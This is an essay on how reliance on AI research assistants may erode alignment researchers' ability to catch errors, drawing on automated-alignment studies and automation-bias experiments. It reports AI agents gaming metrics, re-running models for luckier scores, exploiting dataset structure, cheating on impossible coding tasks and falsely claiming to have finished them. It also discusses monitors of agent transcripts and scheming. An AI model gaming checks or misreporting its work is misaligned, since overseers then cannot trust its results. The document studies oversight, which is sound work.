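# Erosion of researcher judgment through reliance on AI research assistants

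## The judgments that plans for AI-assisted alignment leave to people

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that the term concerns a system's motives. An aligned system can therefore still fail for lack of skill, or help a user commit a crime.

Alignment researchers now use AI assistants to write code, run experiments and plot results. Relying on this help could erode their judgment, making them less able or less inclined to notice when the assistant is wrong. The concern extends beyond the quality of individual papers, because several leading alignment proposals give AI systems a growing share of the research while people keep the decisions that are hardest to check.

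A convenient name for proposals of this shape is hybrid bootstrapping: people and current AI systems together align the next, stronger system, and repeat this with each generation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a clear sketch of the procedure. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and they drew the sketch from other people's plans in order to criticise it. The current system is Agent N and its successor is Agent N+1. One round goes like this:

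1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1.
2. The team combines its evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the research workforce.
4. People and Agent N+1 do the same for Agent N+2, and people delegate a larger fraction of the work.

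Bowkis and colleagues take "safe" to mean "not scheming", where a scheming system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The safety assessment is then a probability, P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). It has to be calibrated, so that about 95 in 100 systems given a 95% estimate are actually safe. A footnote adds that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the team must also estimate whether anyone can assess that research well enough to produce the next assessment. Since people do part of the assessing, the safety estimate should account for their competence.

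The plan starts from an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and every successor must then be safe too. Suppose each of ten successors has a 98% chance of being safe, given that its predecessor was. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. A team that believes the figure at each step is 99.5% will estimate that chance at about 95%. These numbers are invented, but a small overconfidence repeated at each step compounds in this way.

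### From the alignment MVP to hybrid bootstrapping

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed an "alignment MVP" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The name comes from the start-up term "minimum viable product". Researchers would build one system aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to work on the rest of the problem, instead of trying to solve alignment for all future systems themselves. Leike thought the field was short of researchers, not ideas. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so a person might be able to pick the best of a hundred AI-generated proposals, or even a million.

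These plans depend on people recognising good proposals, perhaps with AI help. Leike said so, and argued that if people cannot do this, they will not adopt good proposals from human colleagues either. The argument is fair, but it leaves out the possibility that years of delegating research to AI could weaken reviewers' ability to judge proposals.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in 2023. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AXRP podcast, describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to solve the remaining problems, all within four years. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he still thought evaluation was easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. The team later dissolved, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

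The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 essay is one of the models for the Institute's sketch, asked which parts of alignment research people can evaluate. To meet his standard for an alignment MVP, an AI must safely do this research at least as well as top human experts. He divided the research by how people can check it. They can check empirical research with experiments. For example, if someone proposes that a training method works, others can run it and see. Experiments and formal proofs don't help much with conceptual research, so people check it largely by thinking and arguing about it. Relativity was a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't count as conceptual research on Carlsmith's definition because astronomers could test its predictions. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he considers the human record of judging such work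 fairly weak.

Carlsmith is nonetheless cautiously optimistic. He expects that most of the work needed to reach an alignment MVP is empirical, and that automated empirical research could then test and improve the methods for checking the conceptual work that remains. He grants that the safety case for the MVP is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of experimental results into one estimate of risk. He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Short of hand-off, automated research could proceed without waiting for people, who would review it and step in only when they saw a problem. It is an open question how long a researcher who mostly watches stays good at seeing problems.

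By January 2026 Leike was more hopeful than he had ever been. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the target as a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. He expects researchers to be able to follow what such a model does because "it's our domain of expertise after all". He also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, and acknowledges that "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may be hard to automate. The remark about expertise describes researchers who learned the field largely by doing the work themselves, and the plan requires it to remain true of whoever reviews Agent N+5.

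### What people decide, early and late

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, have no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are troublesome because human judgment on them is systematically flawed, and the Institute argues that errors on these tasks could survive review and end up in the safety assessment.

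The paper sketches an early and a late stage of automation. The main judgments move as follows.

| Judgment | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People set the metrics and the research directions | Agents invent metrics and propose directions; people steer and allocate resources |
| Deciding what an experiment shows | People judge how far a result holds outside the test setting | Agents do much of the interpreting; people review it |
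| Noticing a gamed metric | People ask whether the score rose without the property behind it | People ask the same about metrics that agents designed |
| Weighing the evidence as a whole | People assemble the safety assessment and decide whether it suffices | Agents increasingly assemble it, in less and less familiar terms; people evaluate it |

Bowkis and colleagues compare the late-stage researcher to a funding body that reviews the output of a grant. Grant reviewers rely heavily on having done similar research themselves. Late-stage researchers therefore need the skills used in early-stage work, at a time when they have fewer chances to use them.

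The early column also slightly overstates how much people decide. Even tasks that seem well defined contain small decisions that the agent makes on its own. For instance, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model chooses which behaviours to look for, builds the test situation, interprets the transcript and decides how to present it. A person then weighs evidence that the agent has already selected and framed.

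There is also no test for when to move from the early stage to the late one. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would mean. So deciding to delegate more is itself a fuzzy judgment, which people have to make about the models that would replace them.

### A worked example: deception falls by half

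*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. One of these failures was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again.

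A reviewer who doubts a report that a method "halves" deception should first check how often the untrained model deceived and how many methods the agent tried. Suppose the model deceives on 16 of 200 test items and the agent tries 150 methods, none of which has any effect. If each score is an independent draw from the same 8% rate, the chance that at least one method scores 8 items or fewer, an apparent halving, is about 94%. Scores on a shared test set are not independent, so the real chance would be lower. If the model had deceived on 80 items, luck would almost never produce a halving. These sizes are realistic, since the benchmarks of Chen and colleagues averaged around 200 test examples, and they warn that their agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores.

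Researchers also have to judge what a better benchmark score shows. A model might deceive less because it has become more honest or because it now hedges and declines to answer, and only someone who knows how the scorer treats evasive replies can tell which. The improvement may also not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues found that optimising against a single benchmark did not give a result that generalised. For deception, all three scores that the agents optimised came from one benchmark, MASK, so the evidence for a wider effect comes from the tests the agents never saw: a second deception benchmark and an audit in which another AI system invents new scenarios. The best methods did well on both kinds of test, which counts in their favour.

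The study's summary describes general capability as largely preserved, and every winning method passed the capability check. But the appendix shows that, with a few hundred questions per test, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The winning method for deception lost around ten points on a test of following instructions. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that nothing changed. A reviewer has to know enough about confidence intervals to look for that statement.

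Last, the agent may have gamed the metric. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, most of them re-runs of the same model to get a luckier score; none became a reported result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found subtler cases in an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the weaker model. On programming problems, an agent worked out how to group the solutions by which model had written them, and which groups were more often right. Someone who has never looked through those datasets would see only a high score.

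The honest results in that experiment also needed careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agents reached a final score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week on the problem. But when the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

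Most of these problems came to light because people had designed tests to expose them, hiding the held-out data and writing the rules against copying. Chen and colleagues largely automated the search for cheating in their study. A monitor scanned the agents' transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the flagged ones in full to confirm what had happened. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, and Anthropic wants people to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Both experiments also had a numerical measure of success that people could debate, but Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

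### Four ways the human part can fail

If the deception result is wrong and a reviewer approves it, the signature doesn't show why the reviewer approved it. The possible causes leave different traces and call for different remedies.

The person may never have been able to judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues allow that alignment solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments people cannot follow. In that case no skill has eroded, and more practice would not help. Evidence that people lose skills is not evidence for or against this limit on human oversight.

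Or the reviewer may have been able to judge the work but deferred to the AI. Automation bias means following an automated system's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, when other available information shows the system is wrong. For example, a monitor raises no flag, so the reviewer doesn't open the log that plainly shows the 150 attempts. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. Some complacency is sensible, since nobody can check everything, but trust should be calibrated, rising and falling with how often the AI is right on the kind of task at hand. An agent might write excellent code but interpret its results poorly. A reviewer who trusts its conclusions because its code is good has miscalibrated trust, even though the reviewer's own skill hasn't declined. Deference can appear within an afternoon, and an experimenter can measure it by giving people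 wrong advice and recording their catch rate, the share of errors in AI output that they find.

Deskilling is slower, because the person once had the skill and lost it through disuse. A researcher who used to routinely ask how many attempts were made no longer thinks to ask, even when she has time and is suspicious. Showing this requires a measure of what the same people could do before, or a good stand-in for it, and then a test without the assistant. A low catch rate with the assistant switched on could reflect either deskilling or deference. The two can also reinforce each other, since a reviewer who defers for long enough stops practising.

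Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because an assistant did the work that would have taught it. Testing the same person before and after they used an assistant would show no decline, so a study has to compare people who trained with the assistant to people who trained without it. The tasks that agents take over first are often the ones that teach junior researchers to recognize suspicious results. Leike lists reading model transcripts among the work that Claude now mostly does at Anthropic. The senior people there learned to read transcripts before that, but later agents will also be reviewed by people who may not have learned.

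## Arguments that reliance weakens judgment, and arguments that it need not matter

The worry about reviewers who never learned the work they review is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and former manual operators monitored the computers. She reported some concern that these plants depended on the operators' old skills, which nobody could expect the next generation to have.

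### The operator who only watches

Designers, on Bainbridge's account, automate because they think of operators as unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so operators keep an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks. Mostly they watch the system and take over when it fails. The case that they will do this badly has four premises:

1. People lose skills that they do not use.
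2. Knowledge of how a process behaves comes from controlling it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone does not supply it.
3. Operators of an automated plant rarely control the process.
4. They take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

Automation leaves people least prepared for the situations where they are most needed. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training because they give operators the least practice.

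An operator who is out of practice also finds it harder to interpret the evidence. If the process swings after she adjusts it, she can't tell whether the plant is faulty or her adjustment was clumsy. A researcher who hasn't written an experiment by hand for a year would have the same trouble when her rerun of an agent's experiment gives a different number.

Alignment plans fit much of this pattern, since they leave people the fuzzy tasks and give agents the routine ones. Of the premises in Bainbridge's paper, the one about forgetting has the least support. She cites studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that followed operators as they lost a skill. To show that knowledge fades, she asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later examined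 case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

AI researchers have done little to test whether reliance on their own systems weakens users' judgment. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search of titles and abstracts from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no papers on deskilling. The search could have missed work that uses other terms.

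Researchers also work at a slower pace than Bainbridge's operators, who sometimes had only minutes or seconds. Bainbridge closes by remarking that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A researcher has time to rerun the experiment, look up the statistics or ask a colleague, but this helps only if she suspects an error.

People find it hard to stay suspicious when errors are rare. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

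The half-hour limit probably doesn't transfer to research, since reading a paper is not much like watching a dial, but the low return on checking does. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each output and finds 80% of the errors. If one output in 20 contains an error, she finds one about every 25 hours. If one in 200 does, she finds one every 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time checking. As the AI improves, she has less reason to check carefully and gets less practice at recognising errors.

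Bainbridge also described a problem unrelated to practice. Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An operator who can't follow the decisions in detail can only judge whether they look acceptable. People can monitor the details only if the computer works by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. A laboratory that wants its staff to check AI research closely may have to accept a similar loss of efficiency.

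### Knowledge that comes from doing the research

Some of what a good reviewer knows never appears in papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. An experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean or that a curve has the wrong shape. In the search for solid battery materials, insiders know which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample and which materials several groups tried and quietly dropped.

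Bisht and colleagues use this to argue that models trained on publications are missing something. The same argument applies to people who read finished reports but never run experiments. If agents run all the experiments, junior researchers learn from the same tidied record as the models.

How much this matters depends on whether the knowledge can't be written down or nobody has bothered to write it down. Bisht and colleagues describe a case where recording it was enough. A machine-learning model trained on chemists' unpublished failures picked better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. AI agents can log every failed run, so automated research could leave a fuller record of its failures than human research does. Somebody would still have to read the logs, though, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments an automated monitor did the first reading.

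### Illusions of understanding

If people noticed their judgment fading, they could practise more. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett give reasons to doubt that they would notice. They use "illusion of understanding" to mean a false belief about how well one understands something.

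Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that people rely on what others know, usually to their benefit. But people then mistake that knowledge for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. Experts may be less prone to this in their own field, but Messeri and Crockett leave that open and call for research on how expertise and career stage affect the risk.

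They distinguish three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, researchers believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, perhaps because a model predicts it accurately. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, researchers believe an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects its training data and developers.

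Loss of exploratory breadth is a particular concern in alignment, where agents make the fastest progress on failures that already have benchmarks. A team could fix ten measurable failures and come to think of them as the whole problem. There is some evidence of narrowing across science. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics. The narrowing is modest, and scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

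Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to cure these illusions. A more convincing assistant could make them worse, because the illusions come from misplaced trust and can arise even when the assistant is right. They consider some uses low-risk, such as writing emails or writing code that the researcher could have written herself given enough time. The coding exception covers today's senior alignment researchers well, but it would not cover people who had always had an agent to write their code.

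### Errors that a skilled reviewer would also miss

Bowkis and colleagues attribute the problem to the work rather than to the reviewer. They worry about a team that has failed to find an alignment method but is confident that it has succeeded, and they set aside the case where the team knows it has failed. Their undetected-errors argument doesn't assume that any agent is trying to deceive anyone.

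One argument is that agents that learn from human judgments will make errors on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, and that reviewers will miss those errors because of the same flaws in judgment. Later experiments would expose the errors in most fields, but in alignment an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

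- Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents share weights, training processes and data, so the same mistake can turn up in papers that seem independent.
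- Agents produce a lot of research quickly. Reviewers may feel pressure to hurry, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts.
- Alignment methods for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Both developers have since released newer models. Such misbehaviour is frequent, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that it is often fairly easy to catch. They expect it to become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult.

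All five reasons hold even for a reviewer whose skills are intact. Anyone arguing that skill loss also matters would need to show that a practised reviewer would catch some errors that an unpractised reviewer and every other check would miss. They would also need to show that delegation takes away the practice and that training doesn't restore it.

The extra step is more plausible for some errors than for others. If a script counts how many methods an agent tried before it reported its best score, a reviewer who forgets to ask does little damage. But no script can determine whether less deception in a small open model is evidence about Agent N+1.

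Skill loss could also harm the agents' training. If that training relies partly on human approval, reviewers who miss more errors will reward more errors. The agents' work could then get worse, or at least more misleading, while the reviewers get worse at checking it.

### A model of missed errors

A simple formula shows how much a loss of skill would cost, and what could make up for it:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

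Suppose a team reviews 200 AI-generated research outputs for each new system. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Outputs | Error rate | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in practice | 200 | 5% | 80% | 2 |
| Reviewers lose skill | 200 | 5% | 60% | 4 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | 2 |
| Output then doubles | 400 | 2.5% | 60% | 4 |
| The AI halves its error rate again | 400 | 1.25% | 60% | 2 |

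On these numbers, halving the error rate once would be enough to offset the harm from a large fall in reviewers' skill. Given how fast models improve, that should reassure anyone who fears that any loss of skill is a disaster. But the volume of research is likely to grow too, and each time it doubles, the error rate would have to halve again to offset the growth.

A small drop in the catch rate matters more for good reviewers than for poor ones. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number of missed errors, as does a drop from 80% to 60%. A team that relies on excellent review therefore has to watch for drops that would be hard to detect.

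The formula also treats all errors alike. Suppose five of the ten errors are easy and reviewers catch all of them, while the other five are hard and reviewers catch one. The overall catch rate is 60%, and four errors get through. If a better model stops making the easy errors, its error rate halves to 2.5%, but reviewers still miss four. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training removes the errors people can see, model improvements could follow this pattern, and a falling error count would be poor evidence that review had become safer.

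Most missed errors would do no great harm. Suppose one in a hundred is fatal, meaning that it leads the team to approve a scheming system. If the team misses two errors in each generation, the chance of a fatal one is roughly 2% per generation, and if it misses four, roughly 4%. Assuming the generations are independent, the chance of at least one fatal error over five generations is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) with two missed errors per generation and about 18.5% (1 − 0.96⁵) with four.

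### What correlated errors change

If the generations are not independent, the chance of at least one fatal miss can be lower. In the extreme case, a single blind spot decides the outcome in all five, and the chance is 2%, the same as for one generation. So correlation between generations is not bad in itself, provided the 2% figure for each generation is right.

A team's low estimate of risk may well be wrong, because the team reaches it by adding up evidence and checks, which are worth less than they seem when they are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. If each paper had a 30% chance of being misleading and the papers were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong,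 and every paper misleads when it is, the chance is at least 5%, and adding more papers built on the same theory won't lower it below that.

Correlation between errors doesn't change the average number missed, but it makes them more likely to be missed together. With ten unrelated errors and an 80% catch rate, a reviewer will usually miss between one and three. If the ten errors are copies of one flaw, she has an 80% chance of catching them all and a 20% chance of missing them all. If she misses them, the results of the ten flawed papers will agree, which looks like replication. One advantage of a shared flaw is that once somebody finds it, the team can search for it everywhere.

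Bowkis and colleagues also list the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlation. Reliance on AI could add to these biases. If a whole cohort learned the field from the same assistant, its members might have the same gaps, and a second reviewer would add less than one does today.

### Deferring to a better judge

If the AI is a better judge than the reviewer, she ought to follow it. Suppose the AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, the reviewer is correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions out of 100, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If the reviewer can't tell which four the AI got wrong, she should defer every time, and the result will then be the same whether or not she has kept her skill.

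This is a good argument, and it is probably decisive for many research tasks. But the same arithmetic also shows how much skill can help. If the reviewer could recognise two of the four exceptions without overruling the AI when it was right, accuracy would rise from 95% to 97%, and the team's errors would fall by two fifths.

The argument also depends on knowing the 95% figure, which a team can measure for code or proofs. But the team has no answer key for questions such as whether a set of experiments shows that a new kind of system is safe. It could use the AI's record on easier questions as a guide, but whether that record carries over is another fuzzy judgment.

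Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks, including some that are hard to check, and still do the work themselves in other domains. In full deference, AIs do virtually all the work of aligning their successors and make the strategic decisions. One of the essay's conditions for full deference is that the AIs have good epistemics (sound ways of forming beliefs), even where feedback is poor. A team has to be convinced of this before it hands over. On this view, human judgment has to stay good until the handover, and its decline afterwards might be harmless.

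### Exchanging old skills for new ones

A researcher who stops writing code may get better at something more useful. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, an article on AI-supported scholarship, Mirończuk (2026) separates routine delegation, such as formatting and language editing, from cognitive delegation, where the AI's output shapes which hypothesis, method or interpretation the researcher adopts. Mirończuk thinks even cognitive delegation can be acceptable if the researcher can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims, whether or not she could have produced them from scratch.

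By this standard, a decline in researchers' ability to code, or to design an experiment unaided, would not show that oversight had failed. Some studies of deskilling could therefore measure real losses that matter little for safety.

Delegating engineering to AI could even give researchers more practice at research taste, the skill that matters most. Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research, so researchers could make many more of them in a week if AI did the engineering. Managers of alignment teams value AI help enough that, in an informal poll, they said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools.

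If researchers acquire taste by making decisions, delegating execution to AI should help by leaving them time to make more. But they may acquire much of it while debugging and reading data, which are easily classed as execution. Mirończuk, drawing on earlier work on expertise, describes literature synthesis, study design and writing as practices through which scientists form and keep their competence. On this view, a researcher who delegated all of these would also lose the practice that maintains that competence.

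Researchers also need feedback to learn from practice. A researcher who picks fifty experiments a week and sees the results by Friday will probably get better at picking them. One who judges fifty safety assessments may never find out which of her judgments were wrong, so she could become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. The exchange of skills therefore looks most promising for choosing and running experiments, and least promising for the overall safety assessment.

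### AI critics in place of human checking

Other AI systems could do the checking that people no longer do well. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, says that alignment is still improving even though AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. It also says that developers can use models to monitor other models because they do not see very significant scheming or collusion.

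The missed-error model makes the case look strong. When reviewers' catch rate has fallen to 60% and four errors get through, a critic that finds half of what they miss brings the number back to two. The critic needs to find errors that people miss, but it can do that without being better than them overall. If it found only the errors people also find, all four would remain, however well it scored on a test.

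There is some reason to worry about overlap, at least between AI systems. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret results and propose hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the answers converged on similar ideas. Switching to another provider's model may therefore provide less independence than one would expect. But finding mistakes is a different task, and models that suggest the same ideas might still notice different errors.

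Developers could try to build more variety into AI assistants. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a 2025 essay, Joshua Clymer imagines a population of AI researchers that simulate the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, fail in slightly different ways, and repair each other's faults. He says he doesn't know whether they could repair each other like this.

Critics help most when an error is obvious once someone points to it. A person who would never have found a leaked test name can confirm it in seconds, so a critic can make up for a good deal of lost skill. Critics help less when two AIs give opposite answers about whether a result will carry over to a more capable system, because the person then has to decide between them or trust a third AI to do so. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here too, and adding more critics doesn't answer it.

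### When experiments correct the mistake

Experiments can also catch what reviewers miss, including in current models. Leike wrote an internal memo in early 2025 because he was nervous about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed test cases and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Later that year, fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one group of harmful behaviours in Claude, and Leike now says the memo aged badly.

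Models might also behave well only because they recognise a test, but Leike's team could investigate this too. They found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and the final model was both less aware of evaluations and less misaligned. Leike calls automated auditing, his main measure, very imperfect. Still, a reviewer with faded skills who had misread the early models would have had several chances to correct herself.

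Anthropic gives a similar reason for starting automated alignment research with failures that have public benchmarks. It argues that this work is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark scores the result, rather than a fallible human judge. That is true of the score, but Carlsmith, who is also hopeful about empirical feedback, points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people still have to understand what they are trying to measure well enough to notice when one measurement captures it better than another.

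Experiments are better at correcting wrong ideas when their results show the error quickly and completely. Bisht and colleagues compare mathematics, where a proof checker accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds, with the search for new materials, where a calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and the result still needs interpretation. Alignment benchmarks are fast, but they resemble the calculation more than the proof checker because a score is only a proxy for how a system will behave in use.

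Science often recovers from bad judgment eventually. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Being wrong for that long did little harm because nothing dangerous depended on it. Researchers assessing a very capable AI system may not get a second attempt, and a result that comes after deployment could be too late.

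People with modest skills can still correct many mistakes beforehand by running tests on weaker systems. Leike expects that people will eventually no longer understand what models do on many tasks, and more practice may not help much then. Human skill matters most between these two cases, when people can still follow the research but have no safe experiment to check whether they have interpreted it correctly.

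## Experiments on deferring to wrong advice

Experiments usually measure deference by giving people cases with known answers, along with advice from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. A comparison group judges the same cases without advice. If the advised group does worse on the cases where the advice was wrong, the advice misled them. Most participants in the experiments below were students, pilots or doctors, and none of the studies was designed to test alignment researchers.

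### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Four invented reviewers might respond like this:

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct answers (of 100) |
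|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts three quarters at random | 60 | 15 | 25% | 75% | 65 |
| Distrusts most advice | 48 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 66 |
| Checks selectively | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 84 |

The distrustful reviewer catches 90% of the AI's errors but still gets fewer answers right than the reviewer who accepts everything. A study that reports only over-reliance would make her look like the best judge of the four. Only the selective reviewer improves on the AI, because she accepts right advice much more often than wrong advice.

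A person whose answer matches wrong advice may not have followed it, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own, especially in hard cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and proposed diagnoses. When the doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. In other consultations, the software hid its suggestions, and the doctors still matched the wrong ones 40% of the time.

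So most of that 57% may be coincidence. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +37, which is consistent with no effect. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, but the design is good because it includes an unaided comparison. Without one, a study can't distinguish deference from mistakes that people would have made anyway.

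### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of this kind. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the 80 student participants steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

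Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although their instruments contradicted the aid.

The aid was about 94% reliable, but these students guessed about 82% on average. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to make somewhat fewer errors themselves. But as a group, the students failed to check the aid even though they underrated it, so asking researchers how much they trust an AI model may reveal little about how often they check its work.

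The aid was also useful. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Those with the aid got roughly 11 more events right than the others when it was correct, and roughly six fewer when it was silent or wrong. If each of those six errors had done twice as much damage as an ordinary miss, the students would have been better off without the aid. A higher average score is therefore weak reassurance in safety research, where one missed error could matter far more than the rest.

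Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights that allowed errors of both kinds. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they evidently knew the right procedure but did not follow it.

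### Radiologists and mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

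| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

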